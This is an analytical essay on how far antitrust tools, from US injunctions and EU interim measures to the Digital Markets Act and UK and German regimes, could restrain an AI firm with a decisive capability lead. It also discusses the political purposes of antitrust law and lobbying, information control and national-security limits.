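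Preliminary injunctions are rare in monopolization cases. Before it has seen most of the defendant's documents, a plaintiff has to show that it will probably win, and economists can take years just to define the market. The FTC has an easier task when it asks a court to pause a merger, because it does not have to prove irreparable harm.

Judge Richard Posner expressed the choice as a formula in 1986. A court should grant the injunction if

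P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd,

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants an order it should not have. With a 30% chance of winning, the plaintiff should get the order if Hp is more than 2.33 times Hd. On this approach a weak case can succeed if the danger is great enough.

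The 2008 test is stricter because it requires that the plaintiff be likely to win, so a plaintiff with a 30% chance fails it however great the harm. Some appeals courts still let greater harm make up for a weaker case. The one that covers California, where several leading AI companies are based, accepts "serious questions" about the merits if the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the plaintiff. A rival suing Firm B would have a good reason to file there.

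Firm B's phone deals would be the easiest to suspend, because the contracts are short and a judge could forbid Firm B to enforce the exclusive terms. Cancelling its chip orders would be riskier, since Firm B might lose a year of production even if it later won the case. An injunction could not help against Firm A or Firm C, because a plaintiff would be unlikely to prove that either is doing anything illegal.

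### Interim measures in the European Union

The EU's equivalent is the *interim measure*, which the Commission can impose itself. To do so, the Commission must find an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It has used this power only twice since the current rules took effect in 2004.

In the first order, issued in October 2019, the Commission told the American chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying terms that pushed six customers to buy all or nearly all of their chips for television boxes and modems from it. The Commission had opened the investigation less than four months earlier. Broadcom offered lasting commitments, and the Commission closed the case a year after the order. This is the best precedent for acting against Firm B's chip contracts, although Broadcom was selling chips and Firm B would be buying them.

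The second order is about AI. On October 15, 2025, Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose AI assistants other than its own from WhatsApp's service for businesses. The European Commission opened an investigation in December, and the ban took full effect on January 15, 2026. In March, Meta let rivals back for a fee. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats the fee as having the same practical effect as the ban. On June 9, the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms.

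The order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, until June 2029. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties. Italy's competition authority had moved even faster, ordering Meta to suspend the ban three weeks before the ban took full effect.

Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, defended the order by pointing to the slowness that sceptics usually criticise in antitrust law. Without the order, she said, "it could be too late by the time the investigation is over" (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). She promised to use the power again in similar circumstances.

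Meta is appealing the order, which it calls "regulatory overreach" that lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). This is a serious objection to free access, since other businesses do pay, but a less convincing defence of the original ban. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision also rejects Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them.

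The Commission issued its order just under eight months after Meta's announcement. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double about twice in that period. They would double nearly 13 times before the liability ruling in a case as slow as Google Search. An authority that acts as quickly as the Commission did could still help a competitor with enough money to last several months.

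But the order was easy to write because Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing. Much of the Commission's case rests on the fact that Meta built the service for others and had previously opened it to them. The same reasoning could apply to a dominant AI company that sold its model to developers and then cut off those who competed with it, as Anthropic (which was not dominant) did to Windsurf. Firm C has never let outsiders use its best model, so the Commission would have no earlier terms to restore.

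### Advance rules in Europe

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires very large platforms, called gatekeepers, to follow a list of duties. Among other things, they may not rank their own products above competitors' in search results. The Act applies to certain kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if:

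- it has had at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and
- one of these services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU for three years.

A company then has two months to notify the Commission, which has about two months to designate it, and the company has six more months to comply. For a new service that passes the thresholds at once, that adds up to

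36 + 2 + 2 + 6 = 46 months,

which happens to be as long as the government waited for the liability ruling in Google Search.

The European Commission can act sooner under the Digital Markets Act by investigating a company that does not meet the thresholds and designating it a gatekeeper anyway. It can also impose some duties on a firm that will foreseeably become entrenched in the near future. It aims to finish such an investigation within a year. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in this way. But the service must still be one of the kinds the Act lists. The list includes virtual assistants, which the Act defines as giving access to other services or controlling devices. An AI agent that books flights probably fits that definition, but a model that only answers questions may not.

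The British system is more flexible. Since 2025, the CMA has been able to give a company *strategic market status* in a digital activity if the company has "substantial and entrenched" market power and a position of strategic significance in it. The company must also have a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA has to look at least five years ahead, which lets it consider where AI is going. It took nine months to designate Google in general search, finishing in October 2025. The designation covered the AI answers in Google's search results but left out the Gemini assistant for now. Designation imposes no conduct rules by itself, and the CMA must consult on each rule before imposing it.

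Germany has the broadest test. Section 19a of its competition act, in force since 2021, applies to firms of "paramount significance for competition across markets". It sets no minimum number of users or amount of turnover. The competition authority first decides whether a firm qualifies, considering its money, data, other resources and links between markets. It can then forbid particular practices in a second decision. The first decision alone took about seven months for Google's parent company and 21 for Apple. To qualify, a firm must also be active to a significant extent on platforms or networks that connect different groups of users. A company selling only access to a model could dispute that it meets this condition.

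### Whether users and turnover would reveal a capability lead

User numbers and turnover measure how widely people already depend on a company. They often grow with a capability lead if the firm sells its best model. Firm A and Firm B would probably both pass the European and British thresholds eventually. But each might do so well after its lead became decisive, and a firm with a mediocre model and a popular phone would pass them first.

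Firm A might also sell mainly to banks, armies and software companies. A hundred thousand such organisations could depend on it while it had far fewer than 45 million users. Firm C might have 5 million European users of its older model and none of its best one.

A legislature could instead use a technical trigger. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But that number measures the resources a company put into training, and is a poor measure of how far ahead the company is. If five companies each train a model of the same size above the threshold, all five trigger the rule even though none has a lead. A company that finds a much better method might overtake the others while using less computing power.

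A trigger based on the capability gap itself would fit the purpose better, but it would require regular tests of unreleased models from at least the two leading companies. It would also give a company a reason to deliberately do badly on the tests, which outsiders might not notice.

### The arguments for and against advance rules

Narechania and Sitaraman favour advance rules because the sources of power in AI are already visible, and the companies that dominate chips and cloud computing also own or finance businesses that depend on those products. An ordinary antitrust case would deal with one company's past conduct and leave the next company with the same incentive. They would instead apply rules to a whole layer of the industry before anyone proves harm. These rules could require cloud providers to serve all AI developers on equal terms, or forbid a company that controls one layer from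 owning businesses in another.

A rule of equal terms would bar Firm B from reserving most of the chip supply for itself while it waited several years for a judgment. A rule separating layers could also affect Firm C in a way few other tools do. If Firm C owned its data centres, it would have to give them up and rent computing power like everyone else, whether or not it sold its model. It could still keep the model to itself, and it might remain the highest bidder for computing power.

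The ICLE opposes such rules for AI. It argues that ordinary antitrust law already covers proven misconduct and that nobody knows enough about these markets to say in advance which practices are harmful. A cloud company's investment in an AI lab may shut out competitors or help a new one start, and a ban would stop both. Rules can also deprive customers of products. In 2024 Apple held back several AI features in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, and released them there months after their American launch.

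The ICLE is right that a fixed list of services goes out of date quickly, as the uncertainty about chatbots shows. Its argument is less persuasive for chips, because every generation of models needs them. A limit on how much of the future chip supply one company can reserve would not go out of date so quickly. It could do some harm if it deterred companies from ordering early, since chipmakers rely on large advance orders to build factories.

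Advance rules can also be slow to enforce. The Digital Markets Act's duties began to apply in March 2024, and the Commission opened an investigation into Apple's compliance that month. In April 2025, it found that Apple had broken the rules on letting developers direct customers to cheaper offers and fined it €500 million. A court case would have taken longer, because it would have required defining a market and proving harm. But 13 months is a long time if AI has begun to automate AI research.

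### What Firm C would have to do

Firm C could trigger any of these tools, but mostly through something other than its lead.

| Tool | What could trigger it | Effect on the in-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Buying a company or a stake in one | None, beyond stopping the purchase |
| US preliminary injunction | Exclusionary conduct, such as blocking rivals' chip supply | None, beyond suspending that conduct |
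| EU interim measures | Abusing a dominant position in an older product | Probably none |
| Digital Markets Act | Large numbers of European users of a listed service | Probably none |
| UK strategic market status | Entrenched power in a digital activity | Possible, if the model supports that activity |
| German Section 19a | Importance across several markets | Possible, if the firm uses the model to hinder others |

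The British and German rules come closest to checking a firm with a decisive AI lead because the authorities can look at a firm's resources and future position as well as its sales. But the rules mainly govern how a firm treats customers and competitors. They were not written to make a company share or stop using a model it runs only for its own staff.

A merger review could at least reveal the model. If Firm C tried to buy a chip designer, investigators could demand internal documents describing what its unreleased systems can do. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. It did so in January 2024 with five companies involved in AI partnerships, and its staff published their findings a year later. The same power would let it ask how much of a company's computing power goes to internal research and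 how its best private model compares with the one it sells. Even if the answers showed that Firm C was two years ahead of everyone else, the FTC would still have no violation to take to court.

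## What antitrust law is meant to protect

No American antitrust statute makes power itself an offence. The sceptic's fourth premise explains this by claiming that the law is meant only to protect buyers, but people have argued about the law's purpose since 1890.

### A king over trade

On March 21, 1890, Senator John Sherman of Ohio explained his bill against trusts, which put competing companies under the control of a few people or even one. According to the Congressional Record, he said that a country that would not endure a king as a political power "should not endure a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of necessities.

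Sherman also presented a Michigan judgment about the Diamond Match Company, which had absorbed or bought out 31 match manufacturers and closed all but about 13 of them. The state's chief justice thought it "doubtful if free government can long exist" where corporations could accumulate so much money and use it against the public. Another judge said the fall in match prices was no defence, since the company could raise them whenever it liked.

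But Sherman's speech was also about prices. His bill covered combinations that tended "to advance the cost to the consumer", and he insisted that it would leave lawful business alone. The "king" he warned against was the head of a combination of rivals, which Firm A is not. A Senate committee rewrote the bill before it passed, so Sherman was defending a text that Congress did not enact.

Louis Brandeis, who joined the Supreme Court in 1916, thought dispersed power was worth some waste. Pitofsky (1979), in *The Political Content of Antitrust*, quotes his reply to people who called competition wasteful. Brandeis agreed that it was, but said that democracy was wasteful too and had "compensations" that far outweighed the waste.

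Judge Learned Hand took a similar view in the Second Circuit's Alcoa ruling, *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945). He wrote that great industrial consolidations were "inherently undesirable, regardless of their economic results", and that Congress had wanted to end them partly because individuals were helpless before them. Yet he then said that Alcoa could have a monopoly without having "monopolized" anything. To decide whether it had, he examined the company's conduct and did not consider how helpless individuals were before it.

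The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Northern Pacific Railway Company v. United States* (1958). The railway had sold and leased land on condition that the occupants ship their goods on its line. The Court said that competition lowers prices and helps to preserve "our democratic political and social institutions," but added that even if someone doubted this, the policy of the Sherman Act was competition. The railway lost because its contracts restrained trade, and the government did not have to show that it endangered democracy.

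### Bork and the consumer welfare standard

Robert Bork, a law professor and later a federal judge, thought that courts should not weigh political aims. In *Legislative Intent and the Policy of the Sherman Act*, first published in 1966, Bork (2006) argued that Congress wanted judges to apply a single value, which he called consumer welfare. Legislators might have voted for the Act partly because they cared about farmers and small businesses, but to Bork this did not show that they wanted judges to consider those concerns. Most members of Congress who wanted to protect farm and labour organisations, for example, proposed exempting them from the bill, and none proposed letting courts balance their interests against those of consumers.

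Bork also pointed out that Congress accepted monopolies won by efficiency. An individual is just as helpless before an efficient monopoly as before any other, so helplessness could not have been the test. This is a good argument against Hand, but it is also a problem for the consumer welfare test, because buyers can pay a monopoly price however the firm won its position. Bork replied that breaking up an efficient monopoly would raise prices, but that is true only if the firm's efficiency saves buyers more than its monopoly costs them.

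The Supreme Court used Bork's phrase in 1979, in a case about whether people who buy goods for personal use, in this case hearing aids, can sue over inflated prices. The Court said the debates over the Sherman Act suggested that Congress designed it as a "consumer welfare prescription", in a passage that The Sling reproduces. The Court did not need to decide whether the Act had other purposes to answer the question before it. But the phrase remained in use, and the Justice Department based its 1982 merger guidelines on the same idea. Under the consumer welfare standard, courts and agencies judge conduct by its effect on buyers, through price, output, quality and innovation.

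Bork's own version was looser than its name suggests. *The tempting of antitrust* lists among the leading criticisms that he moved from consumer welfare to total welfare, which counts the seller's gains as well as the buyers', without changing the label. Suppose several firms sell 100 units at $10, which is also their cost. They merge, their cost falls to $7, the price rises to $11 and sales fall to 90. Buyers lose about $95, made up of $90 in higher prices and roughly $5 from the purchases they give up. The merged firm gains

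90 × ($11 − $7) = $360.

Total welfare rises by $265 even though every buyer is worse off. Hovenkamp (2023) thinks Bork severely damaged the standard by counting such cases as improvements. In Hovenkamp's account, courts had always worried about lower output and higher prices, but they did not mention consumer welfare before the late 1970s.

Defenders of the consumer welfare standard value it largely because it keeps social and political goals out of court. *The Goals of Antitrust* (2021) credits this exclusion with making the law more predictable and coherent. Bork complained that Learned Hand never said when those goals should override the interests of consumers, which left judges free to choose.

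Antitrust law could also be misused for political ends. In 1971 President Nixon told an aide that the threat of an antitrust suit against the television networks might be more useful to him than the suit itself. The consumer welfare standard cannot stop a president from making such threats, but it gives a judge a clear reason to dismiss a suit that has no economic basis. That protection matters more now that the President controls both federal antitrust agencies. If a company's political influence were itself an offence, the government could use the law against companies that opposed it.

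### The case for political goals

Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, accepted that economic goals come first but called it "bad history, bad policy, and bad law" to exclude political goals. He feared that concentrated economic power would create antidemocratic pressure and let a few private people decide too much about everyone else's lives. He worried most that a few giant companies would dominate the economy and that the state would then feel forced to control them.

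Pitofsky found his best evidence in the debates of 1949 and 1950, when Congress strengthened Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which covers mergers. Representative Emanuel Celler, a sponsor of the bill, read out a report's claim that industrial monopolies had "brought Hitler to power". The other leading sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, warned that people who could not direct their own economic welfare would also lose the means to direct their political future. These speeches are better evidence than Sherman's of what Congress feared, but they concern mergers, so they support action against Firm B's purchases more than action against Firm A.

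Pitofsky imagined one family buying the leading newspaper in each of the twenty largest American cities. The papers would hardly compete with each other, so ordinary merger analysis might reveal little wrong with the purchases. He still thought the Sherman Act should be flexible enough to deal with the threat they posed.

To limit judges' discretion, Pitofsky would use political values mostly to write general rules, such as a lower market share at which mergers become illegal, and would rarely weigh them in individual cases. He admitted that this could still lead to bad decisions. In 1966 the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains with a combined share of 7.5%, partly to protect small shops, although the largest chains were losing market share and new ones could easily enter. Pitofsky found the result dubious and did not think antitrust law should protect small businesses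 from more efficient competitors. He also accepted that a monopoly won purely by efficiency is lawful, so his approach would not restrain Firm A.

Katz (2020), in *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law*, finds that, like Pitofsky, some early founders of the Chicago School, to which Bork belonged, recognised a political side to antitrust law, and that their successors dropped the idea without explanation.

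Lina Khan and Tim Wu, who both served under President Biden, revived the argument for online platforms. In a 2017 article about Amazon, Khan argued that a test focused on short-term prices misses a company that keeps prices low while it gains control of services its rivals need. In his 2018 book *The Curse of Bigness*, a title taken from Brandeis, Wu argued that concentrated economic power turns into political power. He would have courts ask whether conduct suppresses the competitive process, without having to measure what consumers lost. Hovenkamp dismisses "competitive process" as a slogan that gives courts no useful tools. Either approach would probably make Firm B easier to sue, but Wu's test still requires conduct that suppresses competition, so it may not reach Firm C, which can simply keep its model to itself.

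The German ordoliberals, a group of economists and lawyers formed in the 1930s, went further. Makris and Lubinski explain, in the first of two ProMarket articles, that the failures of the Weimar Republic convinced the group that private economic power could capture the state. The ordoliberals saw competition law almost as part of the constitution. Walter Eucken, their leading economist, wrote that policy should fight economic power itself, not just its abuse.

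Germany, where the theory had the most influence, passed its competition act partly because of concern about corporate power, but did not make holding that power an offence. A 1949 draft would have allowed an authority to break up powerful companies, but the act that parliament passed in 1957 only controlled how dominant firms used their power. Article 102 likewise prohibits the abuse of dominance but not dominance itself.

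### Measuring harm to democracy

In their second article, Makris and Lubinski propose a "consumer-citizen welfare" standard. Authorities would still look at prices and innovation, but would also consider how a practice affects people's autonomy, their ability to organise and the quality of public debate. A merger or practice that made society much more dependent on one firm would trigger a "citizen-impact assessment".

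They suggest using measurable signs of dependence, such as the share of a business's turnover that passes through one platform, or the number of services that would fail if one company did. A similar measure could work for AI. If 70 of a country's 100 police forces relied on Firm A's model and had no adequate substitute, the dependence ratio would be 70%. An authority could learn more about Firm A's power from that ratio than from its revenue. But the ratio would not show that Firm A had done anything wrong, and it would be zero for Firm C's in-house model.

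Makris and Lubinski cite a merger control precedent in which DPG Media was allowed to buy the broadcaster RTL Nederland only on conditions meant to protect the diversity of its content. An authority could similarly attach conditions to Firm B's purchases. Makris and Lubinski acknowledge that unelected experts would be making political choices in the name of democracy, and want courts and parliaments to supervise those experts.

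The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, opposes giving antitrust law goals beyond competition. In ITIF's *Antitrust Undone* (2026), Barnett argues that an authority that tries to keep markets dispersed as an end in itself will stop firms from reaching an efficient size, raise prices and discourage research. He notes that since the late 1970s, when American courts adopted consumer welfare as their standard, the United States has produced the world's leading technology platforms, while Europe has produced none of comparable size.

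This comparison is weak evidence because the two economies differ in many other ways, as Barnett concedes. He also cites iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners that went bankrupt after European objections ended its sale to Amazon. But the objection was that Amazon might shut out competitors. That is an ordinary competition concern, so the example does not show what happens when an authority pursues democratic goals. Barnett argues more persuasively that pursuing such goals has drawbacks. In most markets, the political benefit of a smaller firm is probably too slight to justify much higher costs. A decisive AI lead could be an exception, but an authority would have to identify it in time.

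### What a law is for and what a plaintiff must prove

A purpose can explain why a statute exists without being something a plaintiff can prove in court. Speed limits exist to prevent deaths, but a prosecutor has to prove only how fast the driver was going, not that anyone was in danger. A driver who frightens everyone on the road while staying under the limit has not broken that law.

Monopolization works the same way. Sherman, Hand and the Supreme Court all gave political reasons for the law, but the plaintiff still has to prove monopoly power and exclusionary conduct. Harm to consumers is not enough on its own either, because a lawful monopolist may charge high prices. So making the protection of democracy the law's official purpose would not by itself put Firm A or Firm C in breach.

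The sceptic's fourth premise is wrong, or at least badly overstated, about what the law aims to protect, but it is right about what the law prohibits. A judge might still rely on those aims to accept less certain proof that Firm B's contracts harmed competition, or to order a stronger remedy once the government had proved a violation.

### Making power itself a ground of liability

The fastest change would be for the agencies to revise their guidelines. The 2023 merger guidelines, which the current leadership has kept, already lowered the level of concentration at which the agencies presume harm. The agencies could add that they will also consider how much governments depend on a single AI supplier. But guidelines do not bind courts, so a revision would mainly affect which cases the agencies bring.

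The FTC could also write a rule under its power over unfair methods of competition. *The Morality of Monopolization Law* recounts that Congress created the agency partly to take policy back from the courts. But monopoly power alone is not an unfair method of competition, and having a secret model probably isn't either. Courts may also reject ambitious rules. In 2024 a judge struck down the FTC's ban on most noncompete agreements, and the agency stopped defending it a year later.

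The Supreme Court could go further without a new statute, because the Sherman Act does not define "monopolize". The Court would have to overrule the second half of the *Grinnell* test, which requires wilful conduct. It changed the law's direction by interpretation in the late 1970s and could do so again. A serious objection is that monopolizing is a crime, and Hand thought it would be unfair to convict a firm that had become a monopolist by accident. The Court could try to confine the new rule to civil cases, but the same words in the statute define the offence in both civil and criminal cases.

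A new statute would be the clearest route. Bork doubted that Congress meant the Act to serve broad social ends, partly because its power over commerce was narrow in 1890, but that power is much wider today. Some states are already considering changes. According to ITIF, a California commission proposed in December 2025 to make "fair competition" an aim of state law and to let plaintiffs sue over single-firm conduct without defining a market in some circumstances. Skipping market definition would remove one of the slowest parts of a case against Firm B. The proposal would still require a harmful act, so it would not make Firm A's success illegal.

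A statute that addressed power itself would have to define how much power is too much and what the firm must then do. Congress could require a company to license its model or accept public supervision, without any finding of wrongdoing, once essential public services depend on its AI and have no substitute. Such a law would cover Firm A but not Firm C, on which no public service depends, unless the law also took into account the capability of models that nobody outside the company can use.

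## Political and military power gained outside markets

A firm with a far better AI model could gain political or military power without overcharging a customer or shutting out a rival. It could win over legislators, influence what voters read, become the only supplier an army can use, or build weapons for itself.

### Lobbying and campaign money

In the early 1950s, railroads in the eastern United States were losing long-distance freight to trucks. They hired a publicist, who planted hostile articles about truckers and arranged for supposedly independent groups to repeat the criticism. The campaign helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act and lost in 1961. The Supreme Court held that the Act does not apply to attempts to influence the making or enforcement of laws, even if the only aim is to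 destroy a competitor.

In 1965 the Court applied the same rule to lobbying executive officials. Large coal companies and a union had asked the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage that small mines could not easily pay. Lawyers call the rule *Noerr-Pennington immunity*, after the two cases. It protects the right to petition the government and lets officials hear from the people their decisions affect.

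Political donations do not remove the immunity from antitrust law. A company with about 95% of the billboard market in Columbia, South Carolina, had friends on the city council and gave money and free advertising to their campaigns. The council then restricted new billboards, which mostly hurt a newcomer. In 1991 the Supreme Court rejected the newcomer's antitrust claim and refused to make an exception for firms that conspire with officials. Bribery is still a crime under other laws. Since 2010, companies have also been free to spend unlimited amounts on political advertising that they do not coordinate with a candidate.

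An AI company could therefore campaign for a licensing system that only it could satisfy. Slater observed that many powerful incumbents lobby for regulations that raise barriers to newcomers. The company could probably also exaggerate the dangers of its rivals' models, since the railroads' publicity was also misleading. European law is stricter, at least when a firm misleads an authority that has little discretion. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a finding that AstraZeneca had abused its dominance by misleading patent offices about an ulcer drug.

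A company loses the American immunity if its petition is a *sham*, meaning the petition has no realistic hope of success and the company is using the official process itself to hurt a rival. If Firm B filed baseless objections to every data centre a competitor wanted to build, it could be liable for the delays. Lobbying a private body may also fall outside the immunity. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. An AI company that took over a private body that writes safety standards would run a similar risk.

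Companies can also petition governments through their users. Makris and Lubinski recount that when New York's mayor proposed a cap on Uber's cars, the company added a feature to its app that let people send objections to city officials by pressing a button. An AI assistant with hundreds of millions of users could do this much more persuasively.

Lobbying can also weaken antitrust law. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas*, two bipartisan bills to stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products stalled in Congress under lobbying pressure. Companies may also lobby the White House about a particular case. In 1971 President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to drop an appeal in a merger case against the conglomerate ITT, then relented. The case settled, and a leaked memo later linked the settlement to an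 ITT pledge to help pay for the Republican convention. Baker and Neifer (2026), one of whom worked in the Antitrust Division at the time, find the affair partly encouraging because the division kept challenging conglomerate mergers despite the President's clear opposition.

### What people read and believe

Chatbots can use a search engine to answer questions about events that happened after their training, a step called *grounding*. Stucke argues in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* that grounding could extend Google's power over search to what people learn from AI. Google collects as much data on searches and clicks in 13 months as Microsoft would in 17.5 years. It turned down OpenAI's request for a grounding partnership. A chatbot that does use Google typically receives only the first ten results, so a viewpoint that Google ranks lower may never reach the user.

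In October 2025 Stucke asked three chatbots to assess an article that mentioned the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk the month before. The answers from ChatGPT and Claude treated the killing as an error and Kirk as still alive, while the answer from Google's Gemini was correct about his death. This is weak evidence that Google's search index gave Gemini an advantage, because ChatGPT and Claude had some access to live search and may not have used it.

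Stucke's evidence about publishers is stronger. A publisher that wants to appear in Google's search results must also let Google use its articles in AI summaries, which answer readers' questions without sending them to the publisher's site. Other AI companies have to negotiate for such material. In the search case, the government asked for a rule letting publishers allow one use without the other. Judge Mehta declined, partly because no publisher had testified. He did order Google to share search-index data, but only as a single snapshot, which will be of little use for news.

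Antitrust law can check some of this power. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down Associated Press rules that let member newspapers keep their competitors out of the news agency, and rejected the argument that freedom of the press protected the rules. The Justice Department under Slater likewise argued that antitrust law protects competition between viewpoints in news. Slater thought rival AI systems were the best protection against ideological bias built into any one of them.

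An antitrust violation has to be an agreement or exclusionary conduct. Stucke accepts that a monopolist can make its news coverage worse on its own without breaking Section 2. If Firm A trained its model to praise one party, and people kept using it because it was the best, a court would have no antitrust violation to remedy.

A law against politically slanted chatbot answers would raise First Amendment problems. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show, and that a state may not override those choices to produce a better balance of opinion. Whether a chatbot's answers count as the company's speech is less clear, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them that way at an early stage of a case. A court could probably order Google to supply search results to rivals on equal terms, but an order that Gemini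 be politically neutral would be very hard to defend.

More competition might not improve what people read on social media. Stucke describes an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts from some of 742 social media users for six weeks. Those users spent about 9% less time on Facebook and more time on other sites. A company that removes toxic posts may therefore lose users to one that does not. For this reason, Stucke wants privacy and consumer protection rules as well as antitrust reform.

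### When the government depends on one supplier

A company breaks no antitrust law by becoming indispensable to a government. Like any other buyer, the United States can sue for triple damages if exclusionary conduct has raised the price it pays, but Firm A has not engaged in any such conduct. The government's dependence on a company also gives part of the government a reason to oppose an antitrust case against it, as happened twice with AT&T.

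In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. AT&T was building missiles and managing the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, and it persuaded the Defense Department to lobby for dismissal, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The Secretary of Defense sent the Attorney General a letter, prepared by AT&T, urging him to end the case without a breakup. The 1956 settlement let the company keep Western Electric.

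The second case, which began in 1974, went differently. At trial in 1981, AT&T offered as evidence a Defense Department study which concluded that breaking up the company would harm national security. *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (Greene, 1981) describes how the department produced the study. AT&T's staff attended at least three meetings and supplied a box of materials, and the technical parts came almost entirely from AT&T. Nobody at the responsible defence agency seems to have had the skills to check those parts. AT&T was the only private organisation allowed to comment on the draft, and it received the finished study about a week before the Justice Department did.

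Judge Greene admitted the study because the Defense Department had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger also pressed the Attorney General to drop the suit against AT&T. President Reagan sided with the Justice Department, and AT&T agreed to the breakup.

The same problem could be worse with AI. A ministry that relied on Firm A's model would know less about it than Firm A did, and its officials might use the model to help write their assessment of what would happen if a court broke up the firm.

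### National security and the "national champion"

AT&T's breakup was atypical. O'Keefe's 2020 study, *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, examined twelve American cases from 1916 onwards in which national security influenced antitrust enforcement. O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI at the time, found that the President often settles conflicts between security and economic aims.

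Presidents have often sided with companies when antitrust enforcement conflicted with military or foreign policy goals. Roosevelt suspended most antitrust enforcement from March 1942 until June 1945, after the War and Navy Departments complained that it was disrupting production. In 1952 Truman ordered a criminal investigation of seven international oil companies, but later reduced it to a civil case because he wanted their help with a crisis in Iran. Eisenhower then gave the companies antitrust immunity to produce oil there together. The Justice Department settled with three of them and dropped its last claims in 1968.

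O'Keefe concludes that economic arguments have gained weight over time, but acknowledges that twelve cases are too few to establish a trend. None of those cases involved a technology that officials expected to decide the next war.

The US government has rarely used antitrust law to pursue an unrelated security aim. O'Keefe found one example, and even that began as an ordinary antitrust case. The Justice Department was preparing to sue the United Fruit Company over its control of the banana trade when Guatemala seized some of the company's land. Eisenhower's officials postponed the suit to support the company. After a US-backed coup in Guatemala, they let the suit go ahead to show that they were not acting on the company's behalf.

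A leading AI company would probably argue that it is a *national champion*, a firm whose size and strength the country needs to beat foreign rivals. The argument has some merit. Suppose Firm A leads the best Chinese company by 12 months and the next American company by 6. An order that stopped Firm A from developing new models for half a year would cut the national lead from 12 months to 6. CSET's *Antitrust Investigations Have Deep Implications for AI and National Security* says that action against the largest technology companies could affect America's technological edge, but calls the effects highly uncertain.

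Slater replied that America will win the AI race through competition at home, because rivals push each other to do better. *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick, 2022) calls the companies' security arguments self-serving, since Google, Apple and Amazon are global businesses with ties to China. *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (Sitaraman, 2020) argues that national security is a reason to break up the companies.

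Slater's reply is convincing while several companies are close together, but weaker when one is far ahead, because the others then put little pressure on it. The remedy also matters. Ending Firm B's exclusive phone deals would not slow its research. Dividing its research staff and security team between two new companies could slow research at both and make the model easier to steal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns of such unintended consequences, but also says that antitrust law is not an appropriate vehicle for national security policy. Slater left office in February 2026, so the case for competition has one fewer advocate inside the government.

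### Weapons and surveillance with no buyer

Antitrust law is even less able to check Firm C if the firm builds weapons for its own use, as in Cotra's scenario for Planned Obsolescence. The firm sells no weapons, so there is no price, output or market share to examine. The same is true if it develops tools for breaking into computer networks or a system for watching journalists and officials.

The firm could still violate antitrust law by using these tools to restrain trade. In 1916 the government prosecuted German agents under Section 1 of the Sherman Act for plotting strikes and bombings to stop American munitions from reaching Germany's enemies. It argued successfully that they had conspired to restrain foreign trade. O'Keefe thinks the precedent matters little now, because prosecutors have better laws to use against saboteurs.

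Sabotaging a competitor can also be monopolization. In 2002 an appeals court upheld an award of $1.05 billion against a tobacco company whose salespeople had, among other things, removed and destroyed a rival's display racks. If Firm C hacked another lab to ruin its training run, the lab could bring a similar claim, but it would have to prove who did it and that Firm C had monopoly power or a dangerous probability of gaining it. However, threatening an army does not restrain trade, and having the means to threaten one is not an antitrust offence.

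### Whether dispersing economic power protects democracy

The best argument for relying on antitrust law anyway is that it can act before a company gains political power. A company needs money, staff and suppliers to gain that power, and keeping markets competitive might prevent any company from accumulating enough of them.

If a change in the law would be worth $1 billion to an industry, a monopolist would collect the whole gain and could sensibly spend hundreds of millions lobbying for it. One of a hundred equal firms would gain only $10 million, and would prefer to let the others pay for the lobbying. The economist Luigi Zingales describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the ruling family of Florence, in which money buys political power and political power brings in more money. Competition would break the circle by taking away the profits that firms use to buy political power.

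Germany under the Nazis is the most discussed example. After the war, the American military government set up a branch to dismantle German monopolies and cartels (groups of firms that agree on prices or output). The branch's findings contributed to Representative Celler's claim that monopolies had brought Hitler to power. Crane (2023), in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, rejects that claim. Most big firms did not support Hitler before he became chancellor in January 1933, and most of their political money had gone to his conservative opponents. But Crane argues more narrowly that Germany's concentrated economy made it easier for Hitler to gain complete control of the state over the next year and a half.

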